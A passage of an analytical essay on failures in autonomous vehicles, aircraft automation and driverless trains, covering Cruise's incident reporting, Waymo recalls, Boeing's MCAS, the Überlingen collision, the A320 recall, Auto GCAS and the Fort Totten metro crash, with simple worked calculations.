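Cruise then failed to tell regulators properly what its car had done. According to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024), Cruise says it tried to send them the best record, the car's own 45-second video, which included the dragging, but a poor internet connection let only part of it through. That is a weak excuse, because Cruise could still have described the dragging in words. According to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024), the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for the company, wrote a scathing report on its dealings with regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points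 out that GM was also Quinn Emanuel's client, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

According to Luu, who published detailed notes on the report, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise paused its driverless taxis in every city, and its chief executive and other senior managers resigned. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

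### Waymo in closed motorway lanes

Waymo began running driverless taxis on California's motorways in November 2025. The following spring, its cars started driving into roadworks. The events up to June in this table come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The later ones come mostly from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

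| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car passes a ramp-closure sign and enters motorway roadworks in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more such entries in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts motorway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return its updated cars to motorways |
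| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more incidents in closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its motorways; Waymo suspends motorway rides everywhere |
| 19 November | Waymo recalls 4,488 cars |

For the May entries, Waymo gives two causes, which may have acted together. The software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway, or it failed to recognise the roadworks. Waymo doesn't publish its planning software, but an invented example shows how the two can combine. Many planners add up penalties for the dangers on each possible path and choose the path with the lowest total. Say that entering a closed lane carries a penalty of 100 and staying behind a badly driven lorry carries one of 8. If the software puts the chance that the next lane is closed at only 5%, the expected penalty for moving over is

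0.05 × 100 = 5,

which is less than 8, so the car drives between the cones. If it recognises the cones better and puts the chance at 50%, the penalty rises to 50 and the car stays put. Engineers could also raise the penalty for a closed lane to 1,000. The trouble with a very high penalty is that the car may then brake or swerve because of a single stray cone.

Waymo's June update made its cars better at spotting roadworks, gave roadworks more priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in them. The company also changed how it tracks planned closures and gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade describes riding in a Waymo with his fiancée in May when it sped up among the signs and lights of roadworks.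 Police chased the car before it left the motorway.

On 5 November three Waymos drove into a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were making a "traffic break" on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. In a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody can pass while their colleagues clear debris or a crash ahead. Hogan recalls in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. People can work out what flashing lights and a weaving patrol car probably mean even if they have never seen the two together, but software may have learned nothing that covers the situation.

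The June remedy did not solve the problem. The 13 entries in April and May happened within 38 days, and the 11 incidents in October and November within 40. The remedy may still have lowered the rate per mile, because Waymo enlarged its California service area in August, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes, and has not published its motorway mileage for either period. The DMV stressed that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action, and called Waymo's motorway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles.

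The November recall covers Waymo's entire driverless fleet. Waymo is still working on the software, so for now it is keeping the cars off motorways. It dealt with floods in a similar way. In April an empty Waymo drove into a flooded section of road in San Antonio, and Waymo acknowledges in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow for deep water without stopping. The company removed the roads most likely to flood from its service area while it worked on a fix. Restricting where the cars drive is a crude remedy, but it works immediately, even if the engineers have not yet found the cause.

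### A police officer out of sight

Waymo filed a second recall for the same 4,488 cars on the same day. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash that led to it. On 8 May 2026, police officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo stopped when one of them signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction.

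An officer's signal to stop applies until the officer changes it, even if the driver can no longer see the officer, so the software has to store the instruction and wait for the next one. Uber's test car in Tempe had a related weakness: it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. The officer may also walk away without giving another signal, so the car needs a rule for when to stop waiting or ask a remote assistant. Waymo began releasing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost exactly six months after the crash, according to AutoSpies and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

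### School buses and errors that a whole fleet shares

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users were about to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to make room. The feature had not caused this problem before the release, and nothing in the car had broken.

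Most of the fleet had the new release by mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. It sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knows of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this error. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, but not every violation leads to a citation. In one, according to Michigan Public (2025), the Waymo passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

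One release had given about 3,000 cars the same fault, and one update reached all of them within 12 days. An average error rate doesn't show whether errors are shared like this or scattered. Suppose ten cars pass each of 100 sets of roadworks. If human drivers wrongly enter a closed lane 1% of the time, the 1,000 passes produce about ten entries, spread over nine or ten sites. If the cars are instead driverless, with identical software that misreads only one of the 100 sites but misreads it every time, there are again ten entries, but all ten cars drive toward the same road crew. Seven Waymos in closed lanes on one day in May, and three near Burlingame in November, look much more like the second pattern, which is known as common-cause failure.

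Operators can contain such errors by trying a new release on a few cars first, and Waymo does distribute its software in stages. They can also warn the rest of the fleet as soon as one car makes a mistake, whereas human drivers have only the traffic news. If the first Waymo to enter the roadworks on 18 May had triggered a warning, the other six might have stayed out.

A software update fixes every car only if it corrects every cause of the problem. After Waymo told the Austin school district that it had fixed the problem, the district listed at least five more violations, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished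 the update. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

"Most" is hard to interpret without the numbers, which NHTSA's filing marks as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The first known case came 56 days before the update was complete, and NHTSA opened its query 354 days after. If violations had gone on at a constant rate for that whole time,

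354 ÷ (56 + 354) ≈ 86%

of them would have come after the update. If the true share was 60%, violations had become about four times rarer. But if NHTSA's list ends in January, say, a majority after the update would suggest that it achieved very little. Either way some violations continued, and the query is meant to find out why.

At least one of the school bus incidents may have had a human cause. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes a January 2026 case in which a Waymo stopped behind a school bus, then drove on because a remote agent had mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. A software update would not correct that kind of mistake, but better training or a clearer camera view might.

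### The San Francisco power cut

Another weakness of remote help is that many cars can need it at once. In December 2025 a fire cut power to part of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stalled at the dark traffic lights and blocked streets. Head Topics reports that one emergency vehicle was delayed 40 minutes, that Waymo shut down its service, and that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars in person.

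A dark signal is not an especially hard problem for one car. Drivers treat it as a stop sign, and a car that is unsure can ask a remote assistant. The difficulty comes from the numbers. Suppose that 20 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so that together they answer 40 a minute. If 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive every minute and hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut makes all 800 ask at once, the last car waits

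800 ÷ 40 = 20 minutes,

and it may be standing in an intersection the whole time. Cars stuck behind it may need help too. Hiring twice as many assistants would only cut the wait to ten minutes, so a better solution is software that can cross a dark intersection, or at least park, without asking anyone.

Stopping is supposed to be the safe response when a driverless car cannot continue. It is safe for one car on a wide street, but dozens of stopped cars can keep an ambulance from reaching a patient. Crash rates don't include these stoppages unless someone hits one of the cars.

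### A child in Santa Monica

One morning in January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl after she climbed out of a car stopped in a line of traffic near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Her injuries were minor. The taxi had been travelling at about 17 miles per hour in a 25-mile-per-hour school zone and had braked to under 6 when it hit her. Waymo argues that a human driver would have hit her at a higher speed.

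Waymo's argument concerns the braking, which does seem to have been quick. NHTSA is asking an earlier question, whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school at drop-off time. A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Between the start of braking and the impact, the Waymo's fell by

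17² − 6² = 253.

If a car had begun braking at the same spot from 15 miles per hour, its squared speed would have had to fall by only 15² = 225, so it would have stopped before reaching her. This is a simplification, because the real braking was probably not steady and the girl was moving. Still, it suggests that a driver with slower reactions might have avoided her by noticing the school, the queue of cars and the time of day, and approaching at 10 miles per hour.

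### Whether a good average excuses a bad manoeuvre

Waymo answers criticism of its recalls by calling them routine. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the company describes the two in November as "standard steps" in validating its technology. This is partly fair, because US law requires a manufacturer to declare a safety defect even if it has already repaired every vehicle. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes such a case, in which Waymo's cars had hit chains and gates at low speed and the company filed the recall months after finishing the update. The number of recalls is also a poor measure of danger because a company that looked less hard for defects would have fewer recalls.

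The company also points out that the closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused no collisions or injuries. Hogan, who supports the pause, doubts that the car in the traffic break would have done much harm, since Waymos are good at not hitting things. But 11 incidents without a collision are weak evidence that the risk is low. At 95% confidence, the chance of a collision could still be as high as about 24% per incident, and several cars entering the same roadworks provide less evidence than the same number of separate cases. The people at risk are often workers on foot in a lane they believe is closed. The hand-signal recall did follow a collision.

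Philip Koopman, the safety researcher whose work two senators used against Tesla's statistics, objects to such replies, arguing that a good average does not excuse careless driving in a particular situation. The law already holds people to this standard. A driver who has gone thirty years without a crash still gets a ticket for passing a school bus, and if he hits a child, a court will consider how he was driving at the time. On this view, Waymo has to prevent more harm than it causes and also drive with ordinary care wherever it operates.

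A serious objection to Koopman's argument is that keeping driverless taxis off the road until they made no careless mistakes could lead to more injuries, which would make such a rule hard to defend. People would drive those miles instead, and in the cities where Waymo publishes figures, they injure others far more often than its cars do. The growth of the fleet can also make the record look worse than it is. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data shows the crash rate per mile falling.

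That reply works only for city streets, where the evidence for fewer injuries is good. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes motorways, so there is not yet a favourable average to weigh against the incidents in closed lanes. California's order likewise takes Waymo's cars off motorways but lets them keep working on city streets.

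## Aircraft computers that overrule pilots

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air the way a driverless taxi can stop on the road, so when the pilot's commands conflict with the computer's, one has to override the other, often within seconds. Some functions only warn the pilot, such as the stall warning that shakes the control column, while others move the aircraft's control surfaces without a command from the pilot. The best known of these is MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

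### Why Boeing added MCAS

Boeing wanted the 737 MAX to feel the same to pilots as the model before it, the 737 NG. But the MAX has larger engines, mounted higher and farther forward, and they tend to push the nose up when the wing meets the oncoming air at a high angle. If this angle, called the angle of attack, gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. US rules require the control column to take more force to pull back as a stall approaches, so that pilots don't stall an airliner by accident. In a review, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), which certifies American aircraft, explains that the new engines made the column feel lighter than the rules allow. This happened only near a stall and in very tight turns, where airliners seldom fly.

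Boeing's remedy combined changes to the aircraft's shape with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing first intended it for medium to high speeds and later extended it to low speeds.

MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots "trim" an aircraft by setting the stabiliser's angle so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. The column itself moves the elevators, which are smaller surfaces hinged to the back of the stabiliser. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down, at 0.27 degrees per second and by as much as 2.5 degrees at low speed. A full command therefore took

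2.5 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds,

which agrees with the movements of nine and ten seconds that the flight recorders captured before the crashes.

### One sensor and a command that repeated

A 737 MAX has a vane on each side of its nose to measure the angle of attack, but the MCAS software relied on only one at a time. If that vane read far too high, MCAS pushed the nose down as though the aircraft were about to stall, even in an ordinary climb. Comparing the two vanes' readings could have exposed the error, but the software did not do this.

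Pilots could move the stabiliser back with the trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the vane still read high, another command began five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position. If MCAS moved it 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot restored 2 degrees, the stabiliser would be 3 degrees out of trim after six rounds, more than a single command could have produced. Once the stabiliser is far enough out of trim, the elevators can't compensate, however hard the pilot pulls.

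### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement angle-of-attack vane that a repair shop had miscalibrated, so it read about 20 degrees higher than the plane's other vane. As the nose lifted, the stall warning began to shake the captain's control column, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. The first officer asked air traffic control how high and how fast they were flying.

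When the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They trimmed it back up and later extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. After retracting the flaps again, they countered more than 20 nose-down commands in six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

A different crew had landed the same aircraft safely on its previous flight, with the same false reading. After several MCAS commands, they noticed the stabiliser moving by itself, and the captain used the cutout switches to disconnect its electric motor. When he reconnected the motor, the problem came back almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. The FAA took this as a sign that an average crew could diagnose and handle the failure using existing procedures.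 One success was weak evidence for that, especially as the next crew had just failed. Nine days after the crash, the agency ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure for pilots, and the fleet kept flying while Boeing worked on the software.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, the reading from its left vane jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. No airliner climbs at anything like that angle, so a simple plausibility check could have rejected the reading. The pilots had a shaking control column, conflicting speed and altitude readings, and a general caution alert. After the second MCAS command, they discussed the cutout switches and, judging from the recorded data, probably used them, as the revised procedure required.

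But the aircraft was still out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling to stay level. With the motor disconnected, they could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel in the cockpit, which is hard work at high speed. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs, so someone had apparently reconnected the motor. MCAS activated five seconds later, and the aircraft pitched into its final dive. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash.

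Investigators disagree about the second accident. The Ethiopian report, as summarised in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, attributes the crash to the false reading and the repeated MCAS commands. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought the Ethiopian investigators paid too little attention to the crew's performance, according to AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022). The NTSB also concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the vane, and pointed out that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every operator four months before the crash.

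These objections do little to excuse the design. A calibration error and a bird strike are unrelated, fairly ordinary events, and either was enough to start the same sequence. The Ethiopian crew also crashed even though they seem to have tried the recommended switches.

### What Boeing assumed pilots would do

Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic". The rating determined how much protection the system needed. Boeing based it on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the column and the trim switches, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser if it continued. Indonesia's final report, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, says that Boeing expected a response within three seconds, in line with FAA guidance, and did not examine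 repeated activations.

Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the column getting heavier and watch the nose drop. But the test did not include a failed vane, which on a real flight would also have set off the stall warning and the speed and altitude alerts. Unlike the simulator pilots, who had one problem to diagnose, the pilots in the accidents had several at once, including a stall warning, which would normally be a reason to lower the nose.

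Another alert, "AOA DISAGREE", might have helped the pilots find the cause. The MAX was supposed to display it when the readings from its two angle-of-attack vanes differed, but the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they ...". The pilots were fully engaged, unlike the inattentive drivers who supervise car automation, but they lacked a clear indication of what had failed and enough time to work it out. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with federal rules and guidance, so the weakness was in the certification process as well as in Boeing's analysis.

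### The redesign

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had rewritten the software.

| Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|
| MCAS relies on one vane | MCAS compares both and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS can start again five seconds after the pilot trims | One activation each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold |
| Repeated commands add up | At most 2.5 degrees per event, and MCAS stops while the elevators can still control the aircraft |
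| Disagreement alert works only with an optional gauge | Disagreement alert is standard |

With two vanes, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which one. With a third, it could use the reading that two vanes agree on. Two are enough for MCAS because it can switch off when they disagree, and the aircraft flies normally without it except in the rare conditions for which Boeing added it. The threshold for disagreement is 5.5 degrees because airflow differs slightly on each side of the nose. On both accident flights, the readings differed by much more than that.

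If both vanes fail for the same reason, such as ice, the pilots would depend on the other two changes, which limit the harm a wrong activation can do. The FAA also required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. This is probably the most important change, because it drops the failed assumption that crews would act in time.

### Überlingen, 2002

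A collision over southern Germany in 2002 is strong evidence that the pilot should not always prevail, despite what the MAX accidents might suggest. Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft to detect whether they are on course to collide. It first warns both crews of traffic. If the danger persists, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft's computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots must fly the manoeuvre themselves and should start within five seconds.

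On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots aboard were both flying at about 36,000 feet near the town of Überlingen. The timings in this table come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
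| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS announces "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing; the Tupolev starts down |
| 34 | The Boeing starts down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| 22 | TCAS announces "increase descent" in the Boeing |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not take it in |
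| 8 | TCAS announces "increase climb" in the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. A copilot on the Tupolev, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out twice that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The first time, the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.

Either instruction would probably have worked alone. If both crews had followed TCAS after five seconds, at the standard 1,500 feet per minute, each would have moved

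25 feet per second × 31 seconds = 775 feet,

leaving roughly 1,550 feet between them. The Boeing actually descended about 1,100 feet, so it would have passed well below the Tupolev even if the Tupolev had stayed level. And the BFU thinks that the controller's instruction, late as it was, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also sent the Boeing down.

The controller was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled his main telephone line and the visual conflict alert on his radar. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left. He could not see the instructions TCAS had given the crews, because the aircraft did not transmit them to the ground.

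TCAS can reverse its instructions if a crew does the opposite of what the system announced, but only under strict conditions, which prevent it from switching back and forth. One condition was that the aircraft that had been higher had to be more than 100 feet below the other. These two aircraft descended almost together, so the system never reversed its instructions.

The Tupolev's crew had some reason to follow the controller. The airline's flight manual treated air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions, and the international rules were incomplete, partly contradictory and left pilots free to use their own judgement. However, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS under American guidance. The danger was also known. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board missed each other by about 35 feet after a similar conflict (Albright, 2012,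 *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*).

The International Civil Aviation Organization has since made explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The BFU had argued for a single procedure because in those seconds a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". Each aircraft's computer is also designed to choose a manoeuvre on the assumption that the other crew will comply, so a pilot who follows his own judgement instead takes away the other aircraft's protection as well as his own.

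### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly lost altitude and diverted to Tampa, according to *Airbus orders software fix to thousands of planes* (Ha, 2025). Gulf News' *Airbus A320 recall* reports that passengers were injured. The European regulator, EASA, called it an "uncommanded and limited pitch down", as quoted by The Flying Engineer, and said the autopilot stayed on throughout.

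The pilot's sidestick on an A320 sends signals to computers instead of pulling cables to the wings and tail. The computers move the control surfaces and reject commands beyond certain limits. The suspected computer was the elevator and aileron computer. Airbus (2025) said that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". A computer stores numbers as ones and zeros, and a fast particle that hits a chip can flip one of them. The number 2, stored as 00000010, becomes 66 if the second digit from the left flips. Designers guard against this by using memory that corrects errors or by checking one computer's output against another's. The explanation is plausible, but Airbus inferred it from its analysis of a single event.

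EASA's emergency directive required airlines to replace some of these computers before the aircraft's next flight, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive*. Airbus said the fix was a software change, a hardware change or both. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half the A320 family's global fleet, according to industry sources cited in Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025).

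This response was much more cautious than the one after the 2018 Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people. The immediate remedy then was a revised procedure that relied on pilots to recognise the fault. In 2025 airlines had to fix the computers before flying the aircraft again, even though nobody had died and the autopilot had handled the fault. The fixes caused a weekend of delays and cancellations, which seems reasonable when thousands of aircraft share a possible fault.

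### Saving pilots who cannot respond

Some safety systems have to work without any action from the pilot. A hard turn in a fighter aircraft can drain enough blood from the pilot's brain to cause a blackout, and at night or in cloud a pilot can lose track of which way is up. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of deaths in F-16s happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

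The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. It waits until almost the last moment to avoid interfering with deliberate low flying, and the pilot can override it.

Fighter Sweep describes a case in which an F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet with a student pilot who was unconscious and could not have responded to a warning. Auto GCAS began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. At that speed an aircraft covers about 1,100 feet per second, so in a steep dive it would have hit the ground within about ten seconds.

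The laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, probably because the two pages were written at different times. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and each count depends on somebody's judgement that the pilot would not have recovered in time. But that judgement is fairly safe when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes is harder to check, because the laboratory does not say how it reached the figure.

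### Who should have the last word

There is a good case for giving a computer final authority when it has better information than the human. TCAS had measured the other aircraft's position and coordinated with that aircraft's computer, while the controller was relying on a radar screen he had barely had time to watch. MCAS, by contrast, relied on a single vane. A system that responds to a rare danger needs especially reliable information, because otherwise most of its activations will be false. If an airliner needed MCAS once in 10 million flights, and a vane failed with a high reading once in a million, 10 of every 11 activations would be mistakes.

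A mistaken activation of MCAS after take-off was also more dangerous than one of Auto GCAS, because MCAS pushed the airliner towards the ground. Auto GCAS usually takes the aircraft away from the ground, although a needless activation could surprise the pilot of another aircraft flying close by.

Computers often have the advantage when time is short, because people need seconds to understand a problem before they can solve it. With more time, a person can gather evidence that the software does not use. The first Lion Air crew watched the stabiliser move several times, switched off its motor, tested their diagnosis by switching it on again, and landed. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds to resolve a contradiction that no cockpit instrument could explain.

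Whoever has final authority, pilot or computer, must be able to detect the other's errors. The pilots of the MAX had final authority in principle, since they could reverse MCAS with a thumb switch or cut off the motor. But this was little use because the aircraft did not show them what had failed, and each correction they made allowed MCAS to start again. Software can catch some errors by comparing sensors, but a second person in the cockpit may catch others, as the copilot on the Tupolev did. That is a reason for caution about single-pilot airliners.

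The evidence favours obeying the computer in the last half-minute before a possible collision, and there is no real alternative to computer control when a fighter pilot is unconscious. An automatic function like MCAS, which relies on a few sensors in a situation that pilots may understand better, should stop when the pilot opposes it and stay off.

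## Driverless metros and automatic train protection

Trains are easier to automate than aircraft or cars because they move only along a track, which the railway controls. Metros in Japan and France have carried passengers without drivers since the early 1980s. Railways use grades of automation to describe how much the computer does.

| Grade | Starts and stops the train | Closes the doors | Deals with emergencies |
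|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | Attendant on board | Attendant on board |
| 4 | System | System | System and remote staff |

At grade 0, which the table omits, a driver works by sight alone. From grade 1 up, trains have automatic train protection, which brakes a train that goes too fast or gets too close to another. From grade 2 up, they also have automatic train operation, which does the ordinary driving and must stay within the protection system's limits. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the driving equipment on the Washington Metro follows the lowest of three speeds: the protection limit, the speed needed to keep to the timetable, and the speed that will stop the train at the right place on the platform.

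A grade 2 train driver and the driver of a Level 2 car both watch a machine drive, but the railway doesn't rely on the train driver to notice the train ahead.

### Keeping trains apart

Steel wheels grip steel rails poorly, so a train often needs more room to stop than its driver can see. At 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), a metro train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs

20² ÷ (2 × 1) = 200 metres.

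A car braking at 7 metres per second squared would need about 29 metres to stop. The train also keeps moving while the equipment detects the danger, sends a command and applies the brakes. If that takes three seconds, the train covers another 60 metres, which brings its total stopping distance to 260 metres. Engineers add a margin for worn brakes and wet rails. They also usually assume that the train ahead is standing still, because a derailment could stop it much faster than its brakes would.

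The traditional way to locate the train ahead is to divide the line into blocks, which in Washington are 39 to 1,565 feet long. Equipment feeds an electrical signal into the rails at one end of a block. If the signal reaches the other end, it holds up a relay (a switch worked by an electromagnet), which shows that the block is empty. A train's wheels and axles short-circuit the signal, so the relay drops and the system slows or stops any train behind.

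This arrangement, called a track circuit, shows which block a train is in but not where in the block it is. If a train has almost left a 300-metre block, the one behind must still be able to stop before the block begins, nearly 300 metres earlier than necessary. With communications-based train control, each train reports its position by radio, so trains can run closer together. The system needs a rule for trains whose radios fail, such as keeping other trains away from the last reported position.

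### Stopping when a signal is lost

A power failure or a broken wire also makes the relay drop. The block then appears occupied, and trains behind it stop unnecessarily. This is fail-safe design, in which the failure of a component must not leave the system in a dangerous state. Washington's trains follow the same principle. If a train receives no speed command for any reason, its speed limit defaults to 0 miles per hour.

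After a fault, a train is usually safe once it has stopped, and the equipment that stopped it also holds back the next train. An aircraft has to keep flying, and a car that stops in a motorway lane relies on every approaching driver to notice it.

Stopping isn't always safe on a railway either. A train with a fire on board should normally try to reach the next station, and passengers stuck in a tunnel may have to walk out beside an electrified rail. John Samuelsen, president of the Transport Workers Union, warns in Infobae's *Algunos sistemas de transporte público de EEUU están considerando operar trenes sin* (2026) that an evacuation without staff could be dangerous. His objection is reasonable for grade 4 but weaker for grade 3, which keeps an attendant on board.

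### Fort Totten, 2009

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station. The driver of the moving train and eight passengers died. A track circuit had failed to detect the stopped train, and the control system had commanded the one behind to accelerate to 55 miles per hour.

Five days earlier, technicians had finished replacing a part of that track circuit and raised its transmitter power from 30% to 55% to work with the new part. At that setting, the transmitter produced stray pulses that leaked through the equipment rack into the receiver. The pulses resembled the proper signal closely enough to keep the relay energized, so the block appeared empty even with a train in it. In later NTSB tests, the pulses did not hide a train at 30% or 60% power.

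Almost every train that crossed the block in those five days went undetected. Each lost its speed command there, but had enough momentum to roll on until the system could detect it again. On 22 June one driver was operating by hand, against the rules, because he did not trust the automatic system to stop correctly at platforms. He had slowed to about 25 miles per hour behind another train, so when his speed command vanished, the fail-safe rule stopped his train entirely inside the faulty block, where the system could not protect it.

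The train behind had also stopped, but seventeen seconds later the system sent it forward. A curve and a fence hid the stationary train until it was 470 feet away. Even a perfectly attentive driver could not have prevented the crash from that distance. If she had hit the emergency brake at that instant, the trains would still have collided at about 24 miles per hour, and after a three-second delay at about 44. She did brake, but the damage suggests that they collided at 49.

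A train cannot leave a block without entering the next one, so a record of its movements would have shown that it was still there. But the program that set speeds ignored past positions. The control centre's software did track trains, but if a train went undetected for 30 seconds, the software deleted it from the display without an alarm. Metro had designed it this way because faulty circuits created more than 1,000 phantom trains a week. Track circuits also set off about 8,000 other alarms a week, far too many for controllers to investigate.

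In 2005, two pairs of trains had nearly collided near Rosslyn station after a similar failure, and Metro had devised a better test for its track circuits. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after the 2009 crash knew about the test, which would have exposed the fault at Fort Totten before the crash. Metro later checked 1,482 other circuits and found the same kind of stray signal in 82 of them, eight of which needed correction.

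### Washington's return to automatic driving

After the crash, Metro ordered its drivers to operate every train by hand. This addressed the problem only indirectly, because the automatic train protection had failed, and trains driven by hand also depended on it. A cautious driver might take a blind curve more slowly, but fixing the fault meant testing and replacing the track circuits.

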